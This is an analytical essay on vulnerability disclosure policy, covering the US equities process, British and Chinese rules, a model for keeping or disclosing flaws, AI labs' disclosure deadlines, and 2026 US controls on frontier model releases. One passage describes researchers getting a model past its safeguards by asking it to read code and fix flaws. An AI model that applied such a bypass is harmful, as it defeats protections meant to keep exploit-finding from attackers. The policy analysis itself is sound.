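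It is harder to decide whether the companies should name the weak methods. Soghoian complains that NIST's only statement named no algorithms and that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. The public and policymakers have to work from "breadcrumbs". The missing names make little difference to an organisation that can replace all its public-key methods at once, because the advice would be the same. But most organisations can't, and they need to know which systems to replace first. A manufacturer about to build one signature method into equipment that will run for fifteen years needs the names even more.

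Some systems use an old public-key method and a post-quantum one together, so that an attacker has to break both. Their owners rely on the old method in case somebody finds a serious weakness in the new one. If the old method is weak, they have less protection than they think.

On the other hand, naming a method would tell every rival where to search, much as a rumour led Anil Madhavapeddy's agents to the flaw in OCaml. But the government and the companies have already narrowed the search. They say the weaknesses affect cryptography in use today and advise people to adopt post-quantum standards, which replace public-key methods but not ciphers such as AES. A foreign service will have concluded that the weaknesses are in public-key methods and put its own models to work on the common ones. Continued silence therefore hides less from a capable rival than from a hospital's technicians, who don't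 have time to analyse press releases.

### What the NSA is protecting

A secret weakness in encryption can help the NSA spy, but it can also endanger the American systems that the agency protects. Soghoian writes that many cryptographers regard the NSA as a malicious actor, but that it has been the most useful source of technical information in this affair.

The public warning is good evidence that the NSA wants to protect systems, because an agency that cared only about reading other people's messages would have stayed silent. Foreign ministries can read the guidance too, and each one that follows it becomes harder to spy on.

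But the warning doesn't rule out the other motive. The NSA presumably holds large amounts of recorded foreign traffic, which changing encryption methods can't protect. If the attacks stay secret, foreign governments won't know which of their old messages are readable, and those that are slow to switch will remain exposed for longer. A small research team that coordinates with the NSA would also give the agency an early look at any new attack. The NSA knew of differential cryptanalysis, and it may have already known of these weaknesses too, though there is no public evidence that it did.

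With DES, the NSA seems to have had both aims. It kept quiet about an attack that the cipher had been built to withstand. But a US Senate committee found in 1978 that the NSA had also convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, and a short key helps whoever has the most computers. In 2026 the NSA most likely has similar aims, and wants American systems to change quickly while everyone else learns as little as possible about why.

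The terms of the reported request would reveal a lot about its purpose. If it covers only methods that Americans rely on, and expires once important systems have switched to new encryption, it looks like protection. It would be hard to explain as protection if it also covered Russian or Chinese national ciphers that no American system uses, since keeping weaknesses in those ciphers secret mainly helps the people trying to break them. It would also help to know whether the NSA gave NIST and allied governments the same details it received from the companies, and whether it lets the companies publish weaknesses in the new standards.

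The most direct evidence would be the NSA's own records of what it knew before the companies came forward. If it had known of the same weaknesses for years without warning anyone, then it put protecting its methods ahead of disclosure until outsiders forced a decision. Such records can stay classified for decades. Coppersmith's account of DES appeared twenty years after the events, and four years after Biham and Shamir had published the technique that was being kept secret.

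## Deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it

The US government has a written procedure, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. The "equities" are the competing interests of agencies that want to use a flaw and agencies that want it fixed.

### How the American process works

The US government has had a procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws since 2010, but it did not publish a charter for it until November 2017, six months after WannaCry. The charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), makes disclosure the normal outcome, "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, police or national security work.

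Suppose an NSA analyst finds the missing size check in the invented messaging app. The NSA submits the flaw to the process's secretariat, which the NSA also runs, and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to alert the other members, and any member with a stake has five more business days to agree or object. If one objects, the agencies' experts have seven business days to settle the disagreement. Cases they can't settle go to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and can decide by majority vote. The losing side can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board chooses disclosure, the vendor should hear about the flaw within seven business days where possible.

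Ten departments and agencies sit on the board. The Defense Department (which includes the NSA), the Justice Department (which includes the FBI), the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence have obvious reasons to keep flaws secret. Treasury, Commerce, Energy, State, Homeland Security and the White House budget office are more likely to represent the people a secret flaw puts at risk.

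Under the charter, the board must consider, on the defensive side, how widely people use the product, how likely adversaries are to discover or acquire the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether users would install a fix. On the other side, it must consider how useful the flaw is and whether the agency could get the same intelligence another way. The board also considers how companies and foreign governments would react if they learned that Washington had known about the flaw. The charter assigns no weights to these factors, so two boards could apply the same list honestly and reach opposite decisions.

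Some flaws never reach the board because the charter exempts those covered by partner agreements or sensitive operations. The details of these exemptions are in a classified annex. Buying a tool can also keep a flaw from the board. In 2016, the FBI said it had nothing to submit because it had not bought the technical details of an outside firm's method for opening the San Bernardino gunman's iPhone. This gap matters more as agencies buy more of their tools.

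The government publishes little about these decisions. The charter requires a yearly report with at least an unclassified summary, and a 2019 law requires figures for Congress. The first count became public only in early 2025, through Senator Ron Wyden's office. The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including 10 that the board had chosen to keep in earlier years. The number it still held remained secret, so outsiders can't calculate what share it discloses. Anthropic now reports about as many flaws to open-source maintainers every two days as the US government disclosed in all of 2023.

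In June 2026 President Trump ordered several measures on AI and software flaws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention or change the equities process.

### Britain and China

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own equities process in 2018. Its default is also to disclose. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw first and passes difficult cases to a board that can include other departments. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm, chairs the committee that oversees the process. Both countries review retained flaws at least once a year. GCHQ excludes from its process flaws that an ally has already put through a similar review, and some that nobody would fix, such as those in products their makers no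 longer support.

In the United States, economic departments vote on whether to disclose a flaw. In Britain, the intelligence agencies dominate the early stages and a part of GCHQ supervises the rest, which makes the British process look less independent. But the defensive side holds the senior post in Britain, while the NSA handles the paperwork in the United States.

China's rules of September 2021 give the government knowledge of flaws that its own agencies did not find. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not publish details before a fix exists unless they have consulted the maker and the authorities, and they may not give unpublished flaws to foreigners other than the product's maker. If the maker needs 30 days to write a patch, officials know about the unpatched flaw for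 about 28 of them.

Analysts at the Atlantic Council reported in 2023 that flaws sent to the ministry also reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the American think tank IAPS, describes a system in which the state either reports new flaws to developers or keeps them for attacks. The 2021 rules contain no test for choosing between the two. China may have a secret test, but it has published nothing comparable to the American or British criteria.

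The ministry has enforced its rules. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that records events on servers worldwide. The ministry learned of the flaw about two weeks later and suspended its security partnership with the company for six months. The engineer had followed the practice of coordinated disclosure by telling the maintainers privately, so Chinese companies learned from the penalty to tell the ministry promptly as well.

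### A rule for keeping a flaw

Neither the American nor the British criteria produce a number, but a simple rule shows what the decision depends on. Let V be the value of using a flaw for a year, H the harm if an adversary finds the flaw and uses it, and p the chance that one does so within the year. Keeping the flaw makes sense if

V > p × H, or equivalently p < V / H

If the harm from someone else finding a flaw would be ten times the value of keeping it secret, disclosure is the better choice once the chance of that discovery exceeds 10%. Ablon and Bogart found in RAND's data that the chance was 5.7% a year, which favours keeping the flaw. If discovery ran ten times as fast, the chance would rise to 44%, which favours disclosing it, though nobody has measured a rate that high.

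The 5.7% is also too low for maintained software. RAND's average life implies a rate of 0.145 a year, which gives a yearly chance of 13.5%, already above the threshold. An official using this rule in 2017 with the better estimate would have disclosed the flaw without knowing anything about AI.

But p is the chance that an adversary finds the flaw, whereas RAND counted flaws that somebody made public. If the vendor finds and fixes the flaw, the agency's exploit stops working on updated machines, so V falls. The expected harm also falls, because an adversary that finds the flaw later can do much less with it.

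To separate the effects, let a be the yearly rate at which adversaries find the flaw and v the rate at which the vendor finds and fixes it. The agency can use the flaw until the vendor fixes it, which gives an expected value over the year of

V × (1 − e^(−v)) / v

The harm happens only if the adversary gets there first, so the expected harm is

H × a / (a + v) × (1 − e^(−(a + v)))

With V set to 1 and H to 10, the results are:

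| Adversary's rate a | Vendor's rate v | Value of keeping | Expected harm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.57 | Keep |
| 0.059 | 0.587 | 0.76 | 0.43 | Keep |
| 0.587 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.44 | Disclose |
| 0.587 | 0.587 | 0.76 | 3.45 | Disclose |

Faster searching by the vendor cuts both the value and the harm of keeping a flaw by about a quarter, so the choice stays the same. Only a change in the adversary's rate of discovery alters it. A tenfold rise in rediscovery therefore can't settle the argument for disclosure until somebody establishes who is rediscovering the flaws. If nearly all of them are vendors, the agency loses much of its stock but its old decisions remain correct, whereas many of those decisions are now wrong if hostile services account for much of the rediscovery.

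### What AI changes, and how well anyone knows it

The evidence that AI has raised v is good, at least for the Project Glasswing companies that Mosk studied, but the evidence on a is indirect. Chinese open-weight models can find and exploit serious flaws, and separate runs of one such model kept finding an unpublished way out of Firefox's sandbox. Hostile services are probably running similar searches, but they don't publish their results.

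The companies that see the most duplicate reports have released little about them. Anthropic reports a higher rate of rediscovery as models improve in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), but gives no figure. Silvanovich (2026), writing for Google's Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure*, says language models have increased the risk of several parties, "including malicious ones", discovering the same bug. Both organisations are well placed to know, and both changed their own rules as a result. But they mostly observe discoveries by people who report flaws, who are the people least like a foreign intelligence service.

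The adversary can also obtain an exploit without finding the flaw independently. The Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue without rediscovering it, and Peter Williams sold exploit components he had stolen. An estimate of p should therefore also include the chance of theft and of capture during use, which AI has made more dangerous.

AI probably also lowers V. An agency loses less by disclosing a flaw if it can find a replacement within weeks, and very little if the flaw is one of five it can use against the same version of Windows. IAPS suggests that a state with enough computing power could train systems to find flaws in a particular target's software on demand, "rather than stockpiling a static inventory". If that works, holding a flaw for years in case it is needed becomes much harder to justify. For a hard target such as a current iPhone, replacements may instead become scarcer and V may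 rise.

H is the least certain of all. The estimates are rough even for WannaCry, and most secret flaws couldn't support a worm. The result also depends on whose losses the board counts. If it ignores foreign hospitals, keeping EternalBlue secret looks like a good decision, because American systems mostly escaped.

Disclosure also creates risks, because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Mosk cites an older finding that attacks on a flaw can multiply by several orders of magnitude once it is public. Industrial operators are especially exposed because they tend to patch slowly. In a 2024 survey of 150 organisations, cited by IAPS, only 15% of those running industrial equipment installed patches monthly or more often. But keeping the flaw secret usually only postpones the risk. Unless programmers happen to rewrite the faulty code, the vendor will eventually publish a patch, and organisations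 that are slow to install it will be exposed then.

### Whether disclosure disarms one side

China's example lends support to Richard Ledgett's objection that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". DeSombre Bernsen writes that since 2016 China has been directing zero-days from the East Asian market to its military and intelligence services, partly to deny them to the United States. China also gets longer use from its exploits by continuing to use them after a patch exists. If the United States reported a flaw to a vendor, it would end an American operation that relied on the flaw and give Chinese operators a new n-day to use against unpatched systems.

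Disclosure is less one-sided when the two countries hold more of the same flaws. If the United States discloses 100 flaws and China holds 6 of them, the United States gives up 100 exploits to remove 6 of China's. If China holds 44, the exchange looks far better, especially when the flaws are in software that American hospitals and banks use. NOBUS claims and the disarmament objection therefore both depend on the assumption that rivals rarely find the same flaws. If AI makes that assumption false, both arguments weaken.

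The objection holds for some targets. A flaw in an operating system that only Chinese ministries use threatens hardly any Americans, so H is close to zero for the United States and the rule favours keeping the flaw secret at almost any p. H is much higher for a flaw in Windows, which many Americans use. Ledgett was also arguing against disclosing every flaw, which the charter has never required.

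Disclosure can also weaken a rival. DeSombre Bernsen recommends "burning" the capabilities of malicious actors by getting vendors to fix the flaws they use. If an agency catches a Chinese or Russian exploit in use and reports the flaw to the vendor, the exploit stops working on every machine that installs the fix. The rival loses a tool that took months to build, and the agency loses nothing unless it was keeping the same flaw for its own use.

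### Shorter retention and routine scanning

Proposals to tighten the process predate the AI models that now make them urgent. In December 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended that the government normally get zero-days fixed quickly. The government could use one only in rare cases, for a short time, to collect high-priority intelligence, and after review by senior officials. The PATCH Act, a bill introduced after WannaCry, would have put the equities process into law, but Congress did not pass it.

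The 2017 charter already formally favours disclosure, so a stricter default has to put the burden of proof on officials who want to keep a flaw secret. A flaw could go to the vendor automatically after a fixed period unless senior officials renewed the decision to keep it. That would also solve the problem of reviewing large numbers of flaws. The current process suits a government that finds a few dozen a year, but if a model finds 500 in a foreign ministry's software over a weekend, a board that meets monthly can't discuss each one, and operators might use some and discard them before it meets.

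Keeping a flaw for a shorter time can make sense when most of its value comes early. At the tenfold rate of 0.587 a year, an adversary has about a 4.8% chance of finding the flaw in any one month. With H still ten times V, the expected harm from a month's secrecy is 0.48V. If the agency spreads its spying evenly over the year, it gains only 0.08V that month and should disclose at once. But if it needs the flaw for one operation that yields nine tenths of the value in the first month, it gains 0.9V and should keep the flaw for that month and then report it. In both cases the agency should disclose within about a month, so a yearly review would come too late.

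Reviews could also be timed to new model releases instead of fixed dates, since each release may sharply raise the risk that others discover a flaw. An agency could test this directly by running the best models available to outsiders on the software and checking whether they find any of the flaws the agency is keeping secret. This would give the agency evidence about each flaw instead of a general average, and it is the most useful thing AI could add to the process.

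If an AI scan finds the flaw, that is strong evidence for disclosing it, but a scan that finds nothing is weaker evidence for keeping it than it seems. After 30 failed runs, the chance of success per run could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a rival would have an 86% chance of finding the flaw in 20 runs, and it may also give its model better tools. The agency would also have to run the model on its own computers, because sending a company repeated questions about one component would reveal where to look. This is easy with open-weight models but harder with the strongest closed ones.

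### Who decides about flaws a company's model finds

The equities process covers flaws the government knows about, so the board should consider any that the NSA or the Pentagon finds with Mythos. The Pentagon was using the model to find and patch flaws across the government, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Anthropic decides whether to disclose flaws its own staff find with Mythos, and a bank in Project Glasswing decides for the flaws it finds, subject to whatever it has agreed with Anthropic.

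Tech Brew reports that the partners had asked for confidentiality in those agreements, and that Anthropic later changed the terms to let them share important findings more widely. The Next Web reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for this because the closed programme excluded most bank supervisors. Under the original terms, a flaw that one partner found in shared software could have stayed unpatched at its competitors.

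By November 2026 Anthropic held far more undisclosed flaws than any plausible stockpile would contain. Besides the confirmed flaws it had yet to report, its public dashboard implied about 28,400 candidates that neither the outside reviewers nor any maintainer had seen. A candidate can be any distinct crash or suspicion that the model produced. The reviewers confirmed nearly all the candidates they checked, but Anthropic had sent them the most serious cases first, so a smaller share of the rest may be real. Even if only half are real, a thief who got into Anthropic's files could take about 14,000 flaws in open-source code without having to repeat the search.

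ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* describes Project Glasswing as Anthropic's attempt to build a private-sector equities process. (One of the podcast's guests, the former White House adviser Ben Buchanan, advises Anthropic, as the programme discloses.) Anthropic's decision differs from a government's because a company has no espionage to conduct, so V is zero and the rule always favours disclosure. The company chooses when to disclose, since maintainers can handle only so many reports at once. But it decides alone, with no Commerce Department to challenge it, and it has interests that the public doesn't share, including good relations with a government that is both its customer and its regulator.

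Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws the company finds in open-source programs and in closed-source programs that it has permission to examine. The policy leaves Anthropic a good deal of discretion, since the company may depart from its normal timing for "a compelling security-related reason" and adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances. Some discretion is sensible, such as when one flaw affects hundreds of products, but no outside body reviews how the company uses it.

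### Deadlines at this volume

Coordinated disclosure has depended on a deadline because vendors used to ignore private reports. Since 2021, Project Zero had given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and, if they met that deadline, had given users another 30 days to install the patch. Silvanovich announced the end of that arrangement in November 2026. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and negotiating with vendors over each one was becoming unmanageable.

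Under the new rule, Project Zero publishes a flaw's details a fixed number of days after reporting it to the vendor, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the deadline at 90 days for now, 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028. The fixed deadline rewards vendors for patching quickly, without any bargaining. Under the 90-day deadline, a vendor that releases a patch on day 47 gives its users 43 days to install it before publication, while one that waits until day 90 gives them none. The team can make exceptions to prevent widespread harm, and has done so five times in 12 years.

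For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will shorten its deadline from 90 days to 30 for severe flaws and 45 for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress can have another two weeks. Both organisations allow only seven days if attackers are already using a flaw. By contrast, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) set no deadline by default, on the grounds that more numerous and complex bugs might need more time to fix. It was published in June 2025, when models found far fewer flaws and outsiders were less likely to find the same ones.

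Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about what should happen after a patch. Anthropic will normally wait 30 days before it publishes full technical details, so that users can update. Silvanovich argues that such waiting periods no longer mean much and create "a false sense of secrecy", because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. The experiments on Firefox and Windows patches support her argument for capable attackers. A short wait still denies a ready-made explanation to people who couldn't work out the flaw themselves, but administrators shouldn't treat it as a reason to delay updating.

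Shorter deadlines are risky for volunteer maintainers. By early November most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched, and maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of them. If Anthropic had published everything on day 30, it would have given attackers descriptions of thousands of open flaws. So far it has instead left some findings unpublished past the 90-day deadline. About three weeks after the dashboard's launch, VulnCheck noticed that ten were overdue and 168 more were due in the next month. On 16 November Anthropic acknowledged that some severe flaws were overdue and gave their maintainers 30 more days.

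A disclosure deadline puts little pressure on anyone if everyone expects the finder not to enforce it. But enforcing it against a volunteer with 40 reports and a day job mostly hurts the people who use the software. The sensible course is to enforce deadlines strictly for companies that can pay for repairs, and to send volunteers a tested patch with the report. Anthropic says it will include a patch or a workaround where possible.

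The disclosure deadline also starts running only when the finder sends a report. Anthropic agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending many reports to one project, which is considerate, but the flaws waiting to be reported have no deadline. If a rival's model can find a flaw after 30 days, it can do so whether or not the maintainer knows about it. A second, longer deadline, counted from when reviewers confirm a flaw, would show how long the company has held it.

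### What a published hash proves

Anthropic already has the beginnings of such a record. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a string calculated from the finding's details that would be different if even one letter of them changed. At first the public sees only the hash and a date. After the report goes out, the dashboard adds the severity and discovery date, and once the disclosure window closes, it adds the program's name and the kind of bug. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and confirm that the company did not alter its account. Findings that Anthropic withdraws stay on the list and are marked as such.

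The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes because they come from Anthropic's own records and, according to the dashboard, can be earlier than the day the company calculated or first listed the hash. An outsider can be sure only that Anthropic knew of a flaw by the day somebody saved a copy of the page. The list also covers only about a fifth of the candidates, so it can't prove that the company has declared everything it holds.

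Hashes could help measure rediscovery if more finders used them. Once the flaws were published, researchers could count how many two laboratories had both recorded before either disclosed them. This would give the first good estimate of how often strong models find the same flaws. The count has to wait for publication because two laboratories that describe the same flaw in different words will produce different hashes. An intelligence agency could likewise file hashes of its retained flaws with an auditor, who could check years later how many of them others had found.

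### A clearinghouse with the NSA in the room

Melissa Hathaway, who led President Obama's 2009 review of cybersecurity policy, argues that reporting flaws one at a time is inadequate in the age of AI. In the abstract of her paper, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), she blames decades of software that companies released quickly and never properly secured. She wants governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency response teams to coordinate disclosure nationally and internationally. She also calls for help installing patches on a large scale and for sustained investment in automated repair.

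Her emphasis on repair fits the evidence, since maintainers fix far fewer flaws than models find. International coordination will be harder because a shared system that tells many governments about unpatched flaws also gives each of them exploits. Chinese law is already an example of what a state can do with early reports. Companies will want to know which agencies can read the reports they send.

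The American plan raises the same worry. The executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and infrastructure operators can choose to take part. The clearinghouse is meant to keep participants from duplicating each other's scans, confirm flaws and decide which patches come first. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, warned that the clearinghouse could complement existing practice or quietly compete with it.

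The NSA has the expertise to judge which flaws are dangerous, and it defends important systems. It would also benefit from learning about flaws weeks before a patch. The order contains no rule on whether the NSA may use a flaw during that time, or whether the equities board must consider the flaw. A simple safeguard would bar participants from using anything submitted to the clearinghouse for espionage and require notifying the vendor at the same time as the government. Without such a safeguard, a voluntary American system could come to resemble the Chinese one, and foreign companies would have good reason to stay out.

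### If a government asks a laboratory to wait

An agency that learns a laboratory has found a flaw the agency is keeping secret could ask the laboratory to hold its report for a month while an operation finishes. The reported request to pause cryptography research doesn't show whether any government has asked a laboratory to delay an ordinary bug report to a vendor, because it concerned research into mathematical attacks. The Alibaba case comes closest, because Alibaba also develops AI models, but there the ministry punished the company for failing to tell the state promptly.

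Anthropic's policy would allow such a delay. A request from the NSA could count as a compelling security-related reason, and the company promises to communicate an adjusted deadline only "as appropriate". The public might see only an old hash with no report attached, which could equally be the result of a busy maintainer. A laboratory could make such delays checkable by publishing each year how many reports it had delayed at a government's request and for how long. Telephone and internet companies already publish similar counts of official demands for customers' data, and a total would not identify any of the flaws.

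## Who should have the strongest models

A government that persuades a laboratory to hold back one bug report protects one exploit, but persuading it to hold back a model protects every exploit that outsiders would have uncovered with it. Holding back the model also keeps it from criminals and rival spies for a while, which is the reason governments usually give. Outsiders can't easily tell which effect an official had in mind.

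### Six forms of release

Most people get AI models through general release with refusals. Anyone can open an account, but the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests and adds classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block what looks harmful. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 this way on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. A jailbreak is a way of getting past these safeguards, often by phrasing a request unusually. Anthropic doubts that any company can prevent every jailbreak, so it tries to ensure that each one gives access to little or takes a lot of effort to develop.

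Refusals also hinder defenders, because a classifier can't reliably distinguish programmers checking their own code from intruders studying someone else's. Some developers therefore offer a tier with fewer refusals to people whose identity and work they have checked. OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. A hostile intelligence service could try to gain access by setting up a respectable-looking security company.

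A developer can also choose its users one by one. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and at its launch Anthropic gave it only to a few Project Glasswing partners. In a government preview, officials use a model before customers do. A government with the power to block can stop the release. At the other extreme, developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

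| Form of release | Who can search for flaws first | Whose secret exploits are most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| General release with refusals | The developer, then anyone who gets past the refusals | Few at first, because refusals also stop honest searchers |
| Tiers for vetted users | Security professionals in many companies | Any agency's, in whatever software those people study |
| Selected partners | The partners | Any agency's, in the partners' own products |
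| Government preview | The reviewing government | Rival agencies', if the government reports what it finds |
| Government power to block | The developer and perhaps the government | Hardly anyone's while the block lasts |
| Open weights | Everyone at once | Every agency's, including those of the developer's own country |

Developers combine these forms. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private firms spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards.

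### What Washington did in 2026

The year's first steps were civilian. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The same day, Ball and Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that the administration had no authority to require such testing but could offer it through CAISI and CISA, two civilian agencies that already had the tools.

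President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave the leading role to the NSA instead. The order, as published in the Federal Register, directs several agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. The government can therefore get access before even the defenders selected as partners, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

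Ten days later, the government took a much stronger measure. On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that the ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

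The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read code and fix any flaws, and calls the results minor and previously known. Anthropic later added that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw. Every other model the company tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute, but if its tests are right, the directive did not deprive attackers of this ability, because models still on sale also had it.

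Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless programming requests more often. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a 19-day absence.

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning while both models were still offline. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quotes their view that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) dates the warning to 22 June and adds that the officials called for urgent action. Ten days before the warning, Washington had barred citizens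 of the other four countries from the models those countries most needed to examine.

On 26 June, OpenAI released its new models to only a small group of partners at first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the government had requested this and that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, officials also approved customers case by case. OpenAI complied but objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, global partners and others. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees it was "not our preferred long term model". The government cleared a broad launch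 about two weeks later.

At the start of August, the administration finished the framework promised in the June order, but decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework requires the government to store the models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and keep detailed logs of access, and that the review involves various officials rather than a single agency. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the framework covers closed models and explicitly does not restrict open ones after release.

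In December VandeHei reported that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally delays their release. He also said the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but he doesn't name them or say what was wrong with them. No official document confirms his account, though it is consistent with how the government treated Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

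### Whether this amounts to licensing

The June order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes it as a timid step that places even lighter demands on companies than an earlier draft did. That draft had allowed 90 days for the preview.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, nevertheless describes the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system. Conner explains his reasoning more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step created a licence, but argues that the government now sets the standard a model must meet, helps decide who gets it early and tells companies when they may release it. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after Commerce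 had forced a competitor's models offline, so its consent doesn't show that it felt free to refuse.

Conner writes for a liberal think tank, but critics on the right agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the testing programme was never really voluntary. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

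But OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic, a source told Axios, so the threat can't be the only reason it cooperated. The description of the framework as licensing fits only a few large American companies. Firms the White House did not brief may stay out because they know too little about the framework, Semafor reports, and nobody expects Chinese developers to apply.

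For the companies it does reach, the system works like licensing, but it lacks the published standard, rough timeline and right of appeal that make ordinary licensing tolerable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because officials acted arbitrarily and after the release. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but wants a law to set out a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

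The legal basis for the June action was weak. Commerce relied on export controls, which require companies to get permission before they send certain goods or technology abroad. The rules also treat releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that these rules cover an AI model used over the internet, since users receive answers to their questions but never see the weights or source code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Its letter also cited a provision about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied the ban to every foreigner.

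Commerce could reply that a user who collects enough answers can use them to train a similar model, so access eventually gives away the technology. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from a finished program, which engineers can do with effort, though the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country expressly exclude finished programs. A company challenged the directive in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a judge may never settle the question, and the next developer to receive such a letter will have to decide within hours whether to obey it.

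Secrecy makes any abuse hard to detect. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the campaign group Protect Democracy sued four government bodies on 1 September to obtain the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of participating companies. An advocacy group quoted by Fortune (2026) objected that the rulebook doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it.

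### A reviewer with secrets of its own

The NSA protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and a preview is useful for both jobs. For up to 30 days, it could search a foreign ministry's software with a model that the software's vendor can't yet use. The order makes access subject to appropriate "use" requirements, but doesn't spell them out, and they might forbid this. The possibility isn't far-fetched, as The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* cites anonymous sources who said the NSA could use Mythos in attacks on networks in China and Iran.

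A preview also lets the agency check which of its exploits the new model would expose once it is released. The responsible course would be to tell the vendors at once, so that they can have patches ready before the release. But the agency could instead use those exploits as heavily as possible in the weeks before then. Both courses start with the same test, so no one could tell from a log of reviewers running it which one the agency intended.

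The agency has a further reason to delay a release. If general release of a model raised the imagined agency's yearly loss rate from 0.059 to 0.587, it would lose 340 × (1 − e^(−0.587/12)), or about 16, of its 340 exploits in a month, instead of fewer than two. A month's delay would therefore save about 15 exploits. The agency would lose most of them later anyway, but they might yield valuable intelligence in the meantime. During that month, the flaws behind them would stay open in American hospitals and banks that run the same software.

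An agency with exploits to protect might also prefer general release with strict refusals to other forms of release, because customers would get a model that is excellent at most things but reluctant to look for flaws. The June action had the effect such an agency would want. The government objected to a technique for finding and fixing flaws in code, and Anthropic's remedy made the model less willing to help with ordinary debugging. A cautious regulator with no exploits might have asked for the same change, since intruders can use the technique too. Nobody can infer the government's motive from the decision alone, so the government should have to give written reasons.

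No public evidence shows that the NSA has delayed a model to protect an exploit. Commerce issued the June directive, and TechSpot traces the GPT-5.6 request to concerns at two White House offices. VandeHei doesn't say why the NSA slowed other models. The conflict of interest can also make a reviewing agency too lenient toward companies when it wants early access to their strong models and engineers to help run them.

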